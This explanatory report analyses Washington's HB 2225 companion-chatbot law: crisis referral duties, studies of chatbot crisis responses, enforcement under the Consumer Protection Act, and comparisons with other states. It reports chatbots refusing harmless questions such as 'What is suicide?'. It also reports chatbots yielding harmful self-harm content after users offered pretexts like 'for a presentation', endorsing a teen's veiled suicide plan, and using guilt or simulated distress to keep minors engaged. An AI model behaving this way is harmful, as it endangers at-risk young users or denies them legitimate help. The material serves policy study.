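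The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm". This duty doesn't depend on what the user has said, so it also applies when a novelist asks for details for a scene. Gluck notes that the duty regulates the chatbot's output directly and may require stronger filters and monitoring. The word "describing" covers a chatbot that discourages self-harm but explains how to do it. A chatbot can still discuss why people hurt themselves, or how to help a friend who does.

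HB 2225 defines self-harm as "intentional self-injury, with or without the intent to cause death", so it covers teenagers who hurt themselves but don't want to die.

The referral requirement is stricter than the other two because the legislature didn't qualify it with "reasonable". An operator whose software misses a veiled message may still have complied if its methods were reasonable, but it has a much weaker defence if the software detects the message and the user gets no referral.

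Finally, the operator must publish the details of its protocol on its website and in the app. It must also publish the number of crisis referral notifications it issued to users "in the preceding calendar year". On 1 January 2027, the preceding year will be 2026, when Washington didn't yet require referrals, and the act has no transitional rule. Companies that already make referrals under California's law may have a figure for 2026, but others may have nothing meaningful to publish until 2028.

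### Eating disorders

Washington's protocol must also identify eating disorders, which the California and Oregon laws don't mention. The act treats eating disorders as a kind of self-harm, but its definition of self-harm requires intentional injury, and many people with anorexia don't intend to injure themselves. Because the act specifically names eating disorders, a court would probably hold that operators must look for them.

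The ban on harmful content may not extend to eating disorders, because that clause mentions only "self-harm". If it doesn't, an operator would have to give a crisis line referral to a girl who is starving herself but wouldn't have to stop its chatbot from coaching her to do so. A judge could avoid this strange result by reading "self-harm" to include eating disorders throughout section 5.

Gluck asks how operators would tell harmful language from harmless talk about health. A request for a strict diet might come from a wrestler, a patient following a doctor's advice or a teenager with anorexia. Choosing the right referral is also harder, because a suicide hotline isn't the obvious service for someone with bulimia. Section 5 seems to require a hotline or text line among the resources in every case, but a careful operator would add a service that specialises in eating disorders.

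### What section 5 leaves out

Section 5 does not require:

- clinical or evidence-based methods of detection, which Oregon's law does
- any further step if the user keeps talking about suicide after the referral
- a person to review the conversation
- notice to a parent, which a later California law addresses
- a pause in the conversation, or an end to it
- a report to a state agency.

The link that CBS reporters were able to dismiss on Character.AI would probably satisfy the referral requirement.

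The legislature's statement of intent is broader than the duty it enacted. The statement covers responses to "self-harm, suicidal ideation, or emotional crisis", but section 5 omits emotional crisis. The act therefore doesn't require a referral for a teenager who describes violence at home or hearing voices unless she also mentions suicide or self-harm.

The lack of an evidence-based standard may matter less than it seems, because there is little evidence about young people to base one on. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reviewed the research and found virtually no studies of how well consumer chatbots detect suicide risk in live conversations, and no evaluation framework designed specifically for young people. The lack of any step after the first message is probably the more serious omission, since a user who dismisses that message and keeps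 talking about suicide is the one who most needs a second response.

### How chatbots respond to a crisis

Companion chatbots have done badly in tests. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 companion chatbots with 10 general assistants. A researcher played a teenager in three emergencies, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

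| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the teenager needed further care | 40% | 90% |
| Gave an appropriate response | 22% | 83% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

These figures combine all three emergencies, though the ratings were similar for each. The tests took place no later than mid-2025, so they don't describe today's products, but they do suggest that section 5 will most affect companies that run companion services. Only 7 of the 15 companion services had a content policy on self-harm, while all 10 general assistants did.

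The newest general-purpose models usually notice a crisis but often give incomplete help. For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and crisis counsellors write 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, each with a list of criteria for a good reply. Three AI judges, which the researchers had checked against clinicians' ratings, scored 25 models. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71%.

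In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. Of the 200 incomplete cases the researchers examined, 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. By this estimate, models offered no route at all in about 2% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis. These omissions matter less for HB 2225 because Section 5 requires much less than the clinicians did, and an operator can add an automatic notice to cover what the model leaves out.

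An operator should be careful about filters that cut off the conversation, because a user who gets an empty reply gets no referral. One of the models returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. Its filter blocked 34% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated but fewer than 1% of those in which the user was planning suicide.

Models also seem to adjust poorly to the degree of danger. Rein and colleagues found almost no difference in scores between users contemplating harm and users acting on it. In an earlier test by McBain's group at RAND, a policy research institute, several models consistently avoided direct answers to the riskiest of 30 questions about suicide. But their answers to the other questions did not become more cautious as the risk rose, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

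In DistressBench, the median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content. Teenagers report much worse experiences. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Nobody checked those conversations, and some respondents may have mistaken a clumsy reply for encouragement. But teenagers also use older and less careful products than the ones in DistressBench, and they push back when a chatbot refuses.

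Users have often gotten past a chatbot's refusal by pushing back. Zuromski and colleagues describe tests in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time, in many cases after it had refused and the researchers said the question was "for a presentation" or "for a friend". A filter that blocks the whole subject would also block harmless questions. The review cites research in which chatbots refused to answer "What is suicide?", which section 5 does not forbid them to answer.

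### When the signs are veiled or gradual

Teenagers don't always say plainly that they are thinking of suicide. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten therapy and companion bots, with researchers posing as troubled teenagers. All ten bots reacted at once to explicit talk of suicide. But when a fictional girl with depression said she planned to join her AI friends "in eternity", three bots supported the idea, including both companion bots.

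Her remark is probably an "expression of suicidal ideation" under section 5, because a reader who knows the context can see what she means. Whether missing it breaks the law depends on whether the operator's methods were reasonable. A method that looks only for certain words would be hard to defend now that researchers have shown how easily it fails. (It would also flag plenty of teenagers who say that maths homework is killing them.)

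Some people never make even a veiled statement about suicide or self-harm, but reveal small signs of trouble one after another. Peart and colleagues tested how models respond to such people. They worked with three mental health support workers in London to write a 21-message conversation in which a user asks for everyday help, such as replying to a friend or cooking with pasta and an egg. The user also gives five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as sleeping badly, losing their appetite and avoiding people. One version put all five signs in the last message, and the other introduced them one at a time.

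The support workers decided what kind of response each case called for, from gently suggesting help to putting the user's safety before the task. They expected nearly the same response in both versions, but most of the models responded much more weakly when the signs were spread out.

| Model | Met the support workers' standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
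|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The last column is closest to what a referral law could require, and most of its figures are less alarming than those beside them. But Grok 4.3 ignored the distress entirely in 57% of the conversations where signs of it were spread out.

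Section 5 probably wouldn't require a response in most of these conversations. The researchers wrote the signs so that none stated a crisis, and sleeping badly isn't an expression of suicidal ideation, even alongside four similar remarks. Peart and colleagues criticise California's and New York's laws for leaving out distress that emerges indirectly, and the criticism also applies to Washington's. The legislature would have had trouble fixing this. An operator can test whether its chatbot answers an explicit statement, but it is much harder to specify in advance which five passing remarks should together count as a warning.

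Human professionals also struggle to judge suicide risk. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

Long conversations are also a problem, even when the user has been explicit. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in them, and that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations.

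According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company has since added a separate model that writes short "safety summaries" when a user shows signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can draw on these in later conversations, so that a worrying request doesn't look innocent just because the user opened a new chat. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time. It reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread across separate conversations. The post doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

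Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in June and July 2026, after OpenAI announced these changes, and it still met their standard only 3% of the time when the signs were spread out. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because OpenAI tested acute danger rather than small signs of distress, and the researchers used the bare model without the classifiers and memory that ChatGPT adds. The researchers' result may be the better guide for an operator that builds a companion app on someone else's model, because the app may not have those additions.

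### Crisis referrals and parent alerts in ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested ChatGPT with the same set of prompts before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August 2026, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals. The prompts covered a range of mental health conditions, so some of the missed referrals may fall outside section 5. But the result shows that a large company can still miss many teenagers who need a referral, even with a crisis protocol, advice from more than 170 clinicians and strong reasons to get this right.

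The Institute also tested alerts to parents, which OpenAI offers voluntarily and HB 2225 doesn't require. The testers talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no parent account received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 prompts in one set of 450 warranted a crisis resource, but the testers received just two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

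OpenAI disputes the findings. It told the press that linking a parent's account can take several hours because it must verify that the adult is the parent, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. Common Sense Media, the Institute's parent organisation, replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. That may not be long enough to rule out OpenAI's explanation, but a delay in linking can't explain why older accounts produced so few alerts.

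There is a reasonable case for leaving parent alerts out of the law. According to Zuromski and colleagues, fear that a parent will find out is one of the things that keep suicidal teenagers from seeking help. In some families, telling a parent could also put the child in danger. But some parents, like Juliana Peralta's mother, don't know that their child is confiding in a chatbot. No study has examined which teenagers an alert would help and which it would keep from speaking up.

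### What the published count can reveal

The number of referrals alone is very weak evidence of how well a chatbot protects people. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a companion app has 100,000 users, of whom 500 express suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a year. The operator's detector correctly flags 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the other users. Each flagged user gets one referral.

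- Correct referrals: 90% of 500, or 450
- Users the detector misses: 50
- False referrals: 1% of 99,500, or 995
- Published count: 450 + 995, or 1,445
- Share of referrals that are correct: 450 ÷ 1,445, or about 31%

More than two-thirds of the referrals go to people who expressed no such thoughts, because the detector wrongly flags 1% of the other users, and that is more than twice as many people as the 90% of the 500 it correctly flags.

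The operator would publish only the 1,445. Two other detectors, used on the same 100,000 people, show how misleading that figure can be.

| Detector | Users correctly flagged, out of 500 | Users wrongly flagged | Published count | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 450 | 995 | 1,445 | 31% |
| One that misses more people | 300 | 1,145 | 1,445 | 21% |
| One with fewer false alarms | 450 | 100 | 550 | 82% |

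The second detector misses four times as many people in danger as the first, but someone who saw only the counts would think the two equally good. The third detector is the best, but the same person might suspect its operator of not looking hard enough.

Real rates may be lower than the one in the example. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, a million or more people, showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the first detector would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only 12% of its referrals would be correct. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations. That is usually the right choice, because giving someone a phone number they don't need does far less harm than failing to notice a teenager at risk.

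The count is even harder to interpret because the act requires operators to report the number of notifications rather than the number of people who received them. One user who receives forty notifications adds forty to the total. Operators don't have to separate minors from adults, and the act doesn't say whether to count only users in Washington. Operators also don't have to publish their number of users, so readers can't turn the count into a rate.

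Comparing companies will also be risky because they may count referrals differently. Two operators could make the same referrals but publish very different totals if one counts a phone number inside a chatbot's reply as a notification and the other counts only pop-ups. Published estimates of how often people discuss mental health with chatbots already differ sharply, and *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may be because each uses a different definition.

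A very low referral count can still be a sign that a protocol barely works. If an app with 100,000 regular users reported a dozen referrals in a year, either unusually few of its users mentioned suicide or self-harm, or its detector missed nearly everyone who did. A sudden drop from one year to the next would also be worth asking about. To show that its protocol works well, an operator would have to publish how many people its detector misses and how many it wrongly flags. It could estimate both by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations. The operator could include these figures in the published "details" of its protocol, but the act doesn't require them.

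### Do referrals help young people?

Nobody knows whether a chatbot's referral leads a suicidal teenager to get help. Zuromski and colleagues found no study of whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend, or of what happens to them if they do. The companies may know how many users tap the link, but they haven't published figures for young people. The reviewers all work at Crisis Text Line, which receives such referrals, so they have some stake in the subject, but they say that a phone number is the bare minimum and "not sufficient".

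In interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none said they had contacted a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one. Some found the referral distressing. People may turn to a chatbot in a crisis because they don't want to talk to a person, out of shame or fear of being sent to hospital.

The evidence is better for teenagers who do contact a crisis service. Research suggests that text-based services with human counsellors reduce distress in the short term, and young people say they find them helpful. There isn't enough evidence to say whether these services reduce suicidal thoughts or attempts, but the same is true of most treatments for suicidal young people.

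The difficulty therefore seems to be getting people to use the number once they have seen it. Outside chatbots, programmes that ask people what is stopping them from seeking help, and then address that obstacle, have shown promise. A chatbot could try the same with a girl who says she won't call because her mother would find out. It could also offer a "warm handoff", connecting her directly to a counsellor instead of leaving her to make the call. Some platforms already let users contact a hotline from inside the chat. Nobody has tested whether either approach gets more teenagers to a counsellor.

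A chatbot that responds kindly may also delay help if a teenager comes to feel that talking to it is enough. Zuromski and colleagues raise this as a risk, not an established effect. Evidence that chatbots help is also limited. In one survey of adult students, 3% of those who used an AI companion said it had stopped them from attempting suicide.

Requiring referrals is still reasonable on this evidence, because they are easy to provide and some users may act on them. But an operator that only shows a phone number will probably help few of the teenagers its detector identifies. HB 2225 allows this, but it also allows operators to do better by repeating the offer later in the conversation, letting teenagers contact a counsellor with one tap, and measuring how many accept.

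## Who can enforce the law, and what could a family recover?

Washington's attorney general can sue a company that violates HB 2225, and so can private individuals. But a family whose child is harmed probably can't use the law to get compensation for the harm itself. HB 2225 relies on the Consumer Protection Act (CPA) for enforcement, and Washington's courts allow private CPA claims only for economic losses.

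### How section 6 works

HB 2225 has no penalties of its own. Section 6 makes every violation "an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce", which Washington's Consumer Protection Act (CPA) already prohibits. Both the attorney general and private plaintiffs can therefore sue over violations. Only the attorney general could enforce the CPA when it passed in 1961, but the legislature added private suits in 1970.

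*RCW 19.86.090* allows private suits by anyone "injured in his or her business or property" by a violation. Plaintiffs can ask a court to order the company to stop, to award their actual damages (what they lost), or both. A plaintiff who wins also recovers the costs of the suit, including a reasonable lawyer's fee, and the court may raise the damages to as much as three times the loss.

Two law firms' summaries are misleading about the private claim. BakerHostetler cites a different section, RCW 19.86.093, as its source, but that section only lists ways to prove that a practice harms the public interest. Fisher Phillips says that violators face "statutory damages", a fixed sum that a plaintiff can recover without proving a loss of that size. Section 6 provides no such damages, as an article on LexBlog noted before the governor signed the bill. California's and Oregon's chatbot laws do provide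 them, as does another Washington law tied to the CPA, which lets an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater.

### What a plaintiff must prove

The Washington Supreme Court set out the five elements of a private CPA claim in *Hangman Ridge* (1986). Section 6 of HB 2225 settles three of them in advance.

| Element | Under HB 2225 |
|---|---|
| An unfair or deceptive act or practice | Settled, once the plaintiff proves a violation |
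| In trade or commerce | Settled |
| Affecting the public interest | Settled |
| Injury to the plaintiff's business or property | The plaintiff must prove it |
| A causal link between the act and the injury | The plaintiff must prove it |

Under section 6, a parent only has to show that the company broke one of HB 2225's rules, rather than persuade a court that a chatbot's simulated loneliness is unfair or deceptive. That can still be hard when the rule requires "reasonable measures". The third element is simple to prove because RCW 19.86.093 accepts a violation of any statute that incorporates the CPA or declares an effect on the public interest, and HB 2225 does both.

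### Injury to "business or property"

The fourth element is the main obstacle for families. In *Ambach v. French* (2009), a Washington Supreme Court case, Teresa Ambach had developed a bone infection after shoulder surgery and needed further operations. She sued her surgeon for negligence and under the CPA, basing the CPA claim on the argument that she had lost money as a consumer because surgery cost more than other treatment would have.

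The court rejected the CPA claim because it could not separate her payment for the surgery from her physical injury. It treated medical expenses, lost wages, and pain and suffering as personal injury damages, which the CPA doesn't cover. It said the act was not designed to give injured people "backdoor access" to such compensation.

The Washington Supreme Court addressed the CPA's injury requirement again in *Montes v. SPARC Group LLC* on 2 April 2026, nine days after Governor Ferguson signed HB 2225. A shopper had paid $6 for leggings that the clothing chain Aéropostale advertised as reduced from $12.50, a price it had rarely charged. The majority held that she had no CPA injury because she got the leggings she wanted and did not allege that they were worth less than she paid. An injury can be small or hard to measure, but it must be an objective economic loss, which excludes personal injury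 and mental distress.

Chief Justice Stephens dissented, arguing that the court had long accepted injuries that couldn't be quantified, such as damage to a business's goodwill. But she agreed that the CPA doesn't cover personal injury or mental distress, so even her broader reading wouldn't help most families.

Neither case involved a death, but a court would almost certainly reject a CPA claim for the death of a child. Death is a personal injury, and a definition of property that the court quoted in *Ambach* expressly excludes a person's life.

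| What a family might lose | Does it qualify under the CPA? |
|---|---|
| Peace of mind, through grief or distress | No |
| The child's health, through pain and suffering | No |
| Money spent on hospital care or therapy | No |
| Wages, while a parent cares for the child | Probably not |
| The child's life, and money spent on a funeral | Almost certainly not |
| Money spent on subscriptions or in-app purchases | Possibly |

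A school or health insurer that pays for a child's counselling probably could not recover that cost under Washington's CPA either. In *Ambach*, the court relied partly on a federal ruling that hospitals could not use the CPA to recover costs from smokers' illnesses.

Washington courts have left some room for claims to recover the price of a harmful product. In *Williams v. Lifestyle Lift* (2013), an appeals court said a jury could treat the cost of a deceptively sold cosmetic procedure as a consumer injury, even though the patient said the procedure had also hurt her. The state Supreme Court cited that decision with approval in *Montes*. In *Ambach*, the Supreme Court discussed a woman who broke her ankle in dangerous softball shoes and could not recover her medical costs, but it left open whether she could have claimed the price of the shoes. A family trying to recover the price of a subscription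 to a harmful chatbot would raise much the same question.

The court has also made an exception for insurance. Lewis Brisbois' *Washington Supreme Court Expands Scope of Consumer Protection Act* describes how insurers had used *Ambach* to defeat CPA suits over unpaid medical bills. In 2019 the court allowed policyholders to bring such suits when an insurer wrongly denies them benefits. This exception doesn't help a family suing a chatbot company, because the company never agreed to pay anyone's medical bills.

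### What $20 a month is worth

Suppose a mother pays $20 a month for six months for a companion app that advertises itself as safe for teenagers. The company knows that her daughter is 14 but has done nothing to stop its characters from begging users not to leave. The most the mother could recover is:

- Actual damages: 6 × $20 = $120
- If the judge trebles them: 3 × $120 = $360
- In either case, reasonable legal fees as well.

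If the daughter then needs $6,000 of therapy, the total doesn't change.

Even the $120 is uncertain after *Montes*, because the company will say that the mother paid for a chatbot and got one. Her best reply is that she paid for an app that was safe for teenagers and got something objectively different. If the company had never advertised its safety, she could still argue that a chatbot without the safeguards the law requires is worth less than one with them, but no court has ruled on that. A judge might also award only the difference in value, which could be less than $120. Her claim would probably be stronger if the company had refused her a refund, since the majority in *Montes* noted that the shopper had not tried to return her leggings.

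She must also show that the violation caused her loss. This should be easiest under the rule against soliciting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". If a character tells a girl that she will lose him unless she upgrades, and she upgrades, the violation caused her to spend the money. The company could still cite *Montes*, in which the majority accepted that a shopper can be manipulated into buying something without suffering an economic loss. But the majority was writing about "fungible", or interchangeable, goods such as leggings, and a character that a girl believes she is in love with is hardly interchangeable.

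A family that used a free chatbot has no economic loss of this kind. It can't get damages, and it probably can't get a court order to change the chatbot either, because RCW 19.86.090 requires the same injury for both. A child seriously harmed on a free app could therefore have a weaker CPA claim than an unharmed child on a paid app.

The statute limits the increased award to $25,000, but actual damages in superior court have no limit. A subscriber would have to pay $20 a month for more than 30 years before triple the total reached $25,000.

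Being able to recover legal fees matters much more than trebling, because no lawyer could afford to bring a $120 case otherwise. A class action could also combine many small claims. If 50,000 subscribers had each lost $120, their damages would total $6 million before any trebling. But Montes's suit was a proposed class action, and Morgan Lewis expects the ruling to significantly affect such cases (*Washington State Supreme Court Clarifies Injury Plaintiffs Must Show*, 2026). The firm advises defendants to challenge any theory of harm that is speculative or not economic, before trial if possible.

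A rival company might meet the injury element more easily than a bereaved parent could, because lost business is an economic loss. Section 6 also makes each violation an "unfair method of competition", so a company that followed the rules and lost teenage customers to one that didn't could try to sue, although it would have trouble proving why the customers left.

### Negligence and product liability

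HB 2225 doesn't say that it replaces other claims, so a family can still sue for negligence or under product liability law, and for wrongful death if the child has died. Medical costs and pain and suffering are ordinary damages in a personal injury case. A jury decided Ambach's negligence claims separately from her failed CPA claim. Families can also sue without a chatbot law, as Megan Garcia did in Florida, where the judge let her product liability claims against Character.AI proceed.

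HB 2225 may help families most in these other suits. Under another Washington statute, RCW 5.40.050, a jury may consider the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence. The violation is automatically negligence only in a few exceptions, which don't include chatbots. Suppose a boy tells a companion chatbot that he wants to die, and its operator has no crisis protocol. His parents could use the violation of section 5 to help prove that the company was negligent, and then seek damages that the CPA wouldn't allow.

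The family would still have to prove that the company's carelessness contributed to their child's harm, which companies have disputed in the cases so far. A company might also argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech, not a "product". Because Garcia and several other families have agreed to settle, their cases are unlikely to answer these questions. A family can bring a negligence claim for the harm and a CPA claim for the money it spent on the app in the same suit.

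### What the attorney general can seek

The attorney general doesn't have to prove injury or causation. The Washington Supreme Court, citing a 2017 appeals court decision, was firmer about the injury requirement in *Montes* than Morgan Lewis, which says only that it "arguably" doesn't apply to the state. The attorney general can therefore sue over a free chatbot, and can sue before any child is harmed.

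As the Washington State Legislature amended it in 2024, RCW 19.86.140 sets these civil penalties:

- up to $7,500 for each unfair or deceptive act
- a further $5,000 for unlawful acts that "target or impact" people based on characteristics that include age
- up to $125,000 for violating a court's injunction.

The state has a good argument for the extra $5,000 when a company breaks the rules in section 4, since those rules exist to protect minors. But a company whose chatbot pleads with users of all ages not to leave would answer that it doesn't treat anyone differently because of age.

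Neither HB 2225 nor the penalty section specifies how to count violations. Suppose a company never shows the hourly notice to 1,000 users it knows are minors, all of whom chat for hours at a time. If each child counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $7.5 million, or $12.5 million with the extra penalty. The maximum is far higher if each missed notice counts separately. The state keeps the penalties, but a court can also order a company to return customers' money.

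The penalty for an unfair or deceptive act did not increase between 1970 and 2021, and the legislature found that Washington's penalties were among the lowest in the country. The legislature now requires the attorney general's office to review every five years whether the maximum penalties deter violations. The next review is due by December 2027, near the end of HB 2225's first year in force.

### The dispute over private suits

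At a House committee meeting on 23 January 2026, Representative Barnard proposed an amendment to let only the attorney general enforce HB 2225, according to Citizen Portal's AI-generated summary, *Committee advances AI "companion chatbot" substitute after rejecting private-rights amendment* (2026). She said the amendment would prevent many weak lawsuits that could burden the courts, and that companies would still answer to the attorney general. The committee rejected it on a voice vote. Barnard had also sponsored a substitute for the whole bill, which Pincus said would also have weakened enforcement, but the committee chose Representative Thomas's version.

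CCIA objected more broadly in its letter to the Senate committee. It warned that CPA enforcement of vague rules would have a "chilling effect", because companies might stop offering chatbots in Washington, and that small companies would suffer most. Barnard's amendment would have met only part of this objection, because CCIA mentioned both frivolous litigation and the civil penalties that only the state can seek.

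Supporters of private suits doubted that the attorney general could enforce the law alone. Pincus told the committee that many chatbot companies would ignore the law if they thought they could get away with it, and that private suits were especially important because the attorney general's office was short of money. He also recalled that Katy Ruckle, the state's chief privacy officer, had called the private right of action vital.

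Both sides seem to have expected more from private suits than the CPA is likely to deliver. *Ambach* had excluded personal injuries from CPA claims 17 years before the legislature's final vote, and the court decided *Montes* three weeks after it. Barnard expected many weak lawsuits, but the injury requirement should now stop a lot of them early. Her amendment would have made little difference to a family whose loss is a child's health or life, since that family has no CPA claim for that loss. With private suits limited, enforcement will depend heavily on the attorney general, which makes Pincus's point about money more important.

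Attorney General Nick Brown's office had tried to avoid this outcome. It filed a brief in *Montes* in support of the shopper.

### What the attorney general already does on chatbots

Brown's main public action on companion chatbots so far came on 14 October 2026, when he and 39 other attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy. According to the Illinois Attorney General, several states had investigated the company after a wrongful death suit in 2024 and identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The coalition reserved the right to challenge any sale.

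Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Washington, 40 other states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data in November. The states objected that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their chats. At their urging, the court appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect users' privacy. The states' filings concern the terms of a sale, so they don't seek penalties for what the chatbots said to children.

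Washington did not join the eight states that sued OpenAI, also on 14 October, and does not appear to have filed a similar suit as of early December. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists the eight as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. OpenAI responded that it had added parental controls, break reminders and other protections for younger users. Florida had sued in June, and Oregon sued on 17 November for $2.035 billion, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026).

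The eight states sued under their general consumer protection laws, and Brown could bring a similar case under the CPA without waiting for HB 2225. He would have to convince a court that a chatbot's design was unfair or deceptive. For conduct from January 2027 on, he could instead show that a company had broken a specific rule in HB 2225, such as the one against chatbots simulating distress when a minor wants to leave.

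His office has experience with large cases about children's safety online. In August 2026 it announced a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and a group of states over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. *AG Brown announces largest Big Tech settlement in history* (Washington State Office of the Attorney General, 2026) calls it the largest state consumer protection settlement since the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, describes the OpenAI suits as extending the same scrutiny from social media to AI. States can work together to share the cost of suing a very large company, but they are less likely to do so for a small companion app with a few thousand users in Washington. If that app is free, the families who use it probably can't sue under the CPA either.

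## Why did commentators call these the strongest protections for minors?

Only BakerHostetler seems to have made the claim outright. In an article dated 7 April 2026, the firm compared HB 2225 with the laws of California, New York and Oregon and wrote that Washington's law "creates the strongest protections for both the general population and minors". Other commentators called parts of the law unusually strict or detailed, but several thought Oregon's law went further in some respect.

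### Who said what

The Future of Privacy Forum came closest to agreeing, calling Washington's requirements the "most prescriptive" of the three West Coast laws and its limits on how chatbots keep minors engaged "significantly more expansive" than Oregon's. A prescriptive law spells out in detail what companies must do, which doesn't necessarily make it more protective. But the Forum called Oregon's law the most prescriptive on crisis protocols.

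Fisher Phillips described HB 2225 as "the first legislation with prohibitions of this nature", referring to its bans on manipulation. It was first by a week. Governor Ferguson signed it on 24 March, and Oregon enacted its law, which also restricts manipulation, on 31 March. Oregon's legislature had finished its work on 5 March, six days before Washington's final vote, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState thought Washington took "a broader approach" than Oregon, citing the hourly reminders and the inclusion of eating disorders.

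Some lawyers were more impressed by Oregon's law, SB 1546. In the week Ferguson signed HB 2225, Zweifel-Keegan called it a "prime example" of the stringent new bills, but added that Oregon's "goes even farther" by offering statutory damages. The law firm Baker Botts titled its article *Oregon SB 1546: The First Chatbot Law With Real Teeth* because people can sue for $1,000 per violation, although California's law already allowed that. The article also describes hourly reminders for minors and a duty to interrupt conversations, but the text that Oregon's legislature passed contains neither.

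Other commentators didn't rank the laws. Mayer Brown wrote that Oregon and Washington "surpass California in certain areas" but "closely follow the California model". Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) described the rules for minors but didn't compare them with other states'. In *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, Tulfo and Liu (2026) interviewed the bill's sponsor, Representative Callan, and described the bill's provisions as similar to California's.

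Gluck notes that Oregon's bill had been law for a week by 7 April, but BakerHostetler wrote in its article that the bill was still awaiting the governor's signature. The mistake doesn't affect the firm's comparison, because the bill's wording was already final.

### The reasons, checked against the other laws

Commentators rated Washington's law highly mainly because it covers chatbots directed at minors as well as users known to be minors, requires hourly reminders, bans suggestive dialogue, lists many manipulative techniques and lets private individuals sue. The table compares these features with those of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and New York's original companion law, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces as *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

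| Feature | Washington | California | Oregon | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers extra protection for minors | Operator knows the user is a minor, or chatbot is directed to minors | Operator knows | Operator knows or has reason to believe | Nothing; all ages get the same protection |
| Reminders to minors | At the start and every hour | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | At the start and every three hours |
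| Sexual content with minors | Explicit content and suggestive dialogue | Explicit images, and directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | Explicit images, suggesting that a minor engage in sexual conduct, and some innuendo | No rule |
| Manipulation of minors | Eight listed techniques, and others like them | No rule | Reward systems, guilt or distress at goodbye, and false claims about the chatbot | No rule |
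| Private lawsuits | Yes, for economic losses | Yes, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Same as California | No |

Washington's law is clearly stronger for minors than New York's on all five points, and stronger than California's on the first four. The comparison with Oregon's is much closer.

### Which minors and which chatbots

BakerHostetler was right that only Washington's law explicitly covers both users known to be minors and chatbots directed at minors. This is an advantage over California's law, under which a company could sell a chatbot toy for eight-year-olds and avoid the rules for minors by never learning its users' ages.

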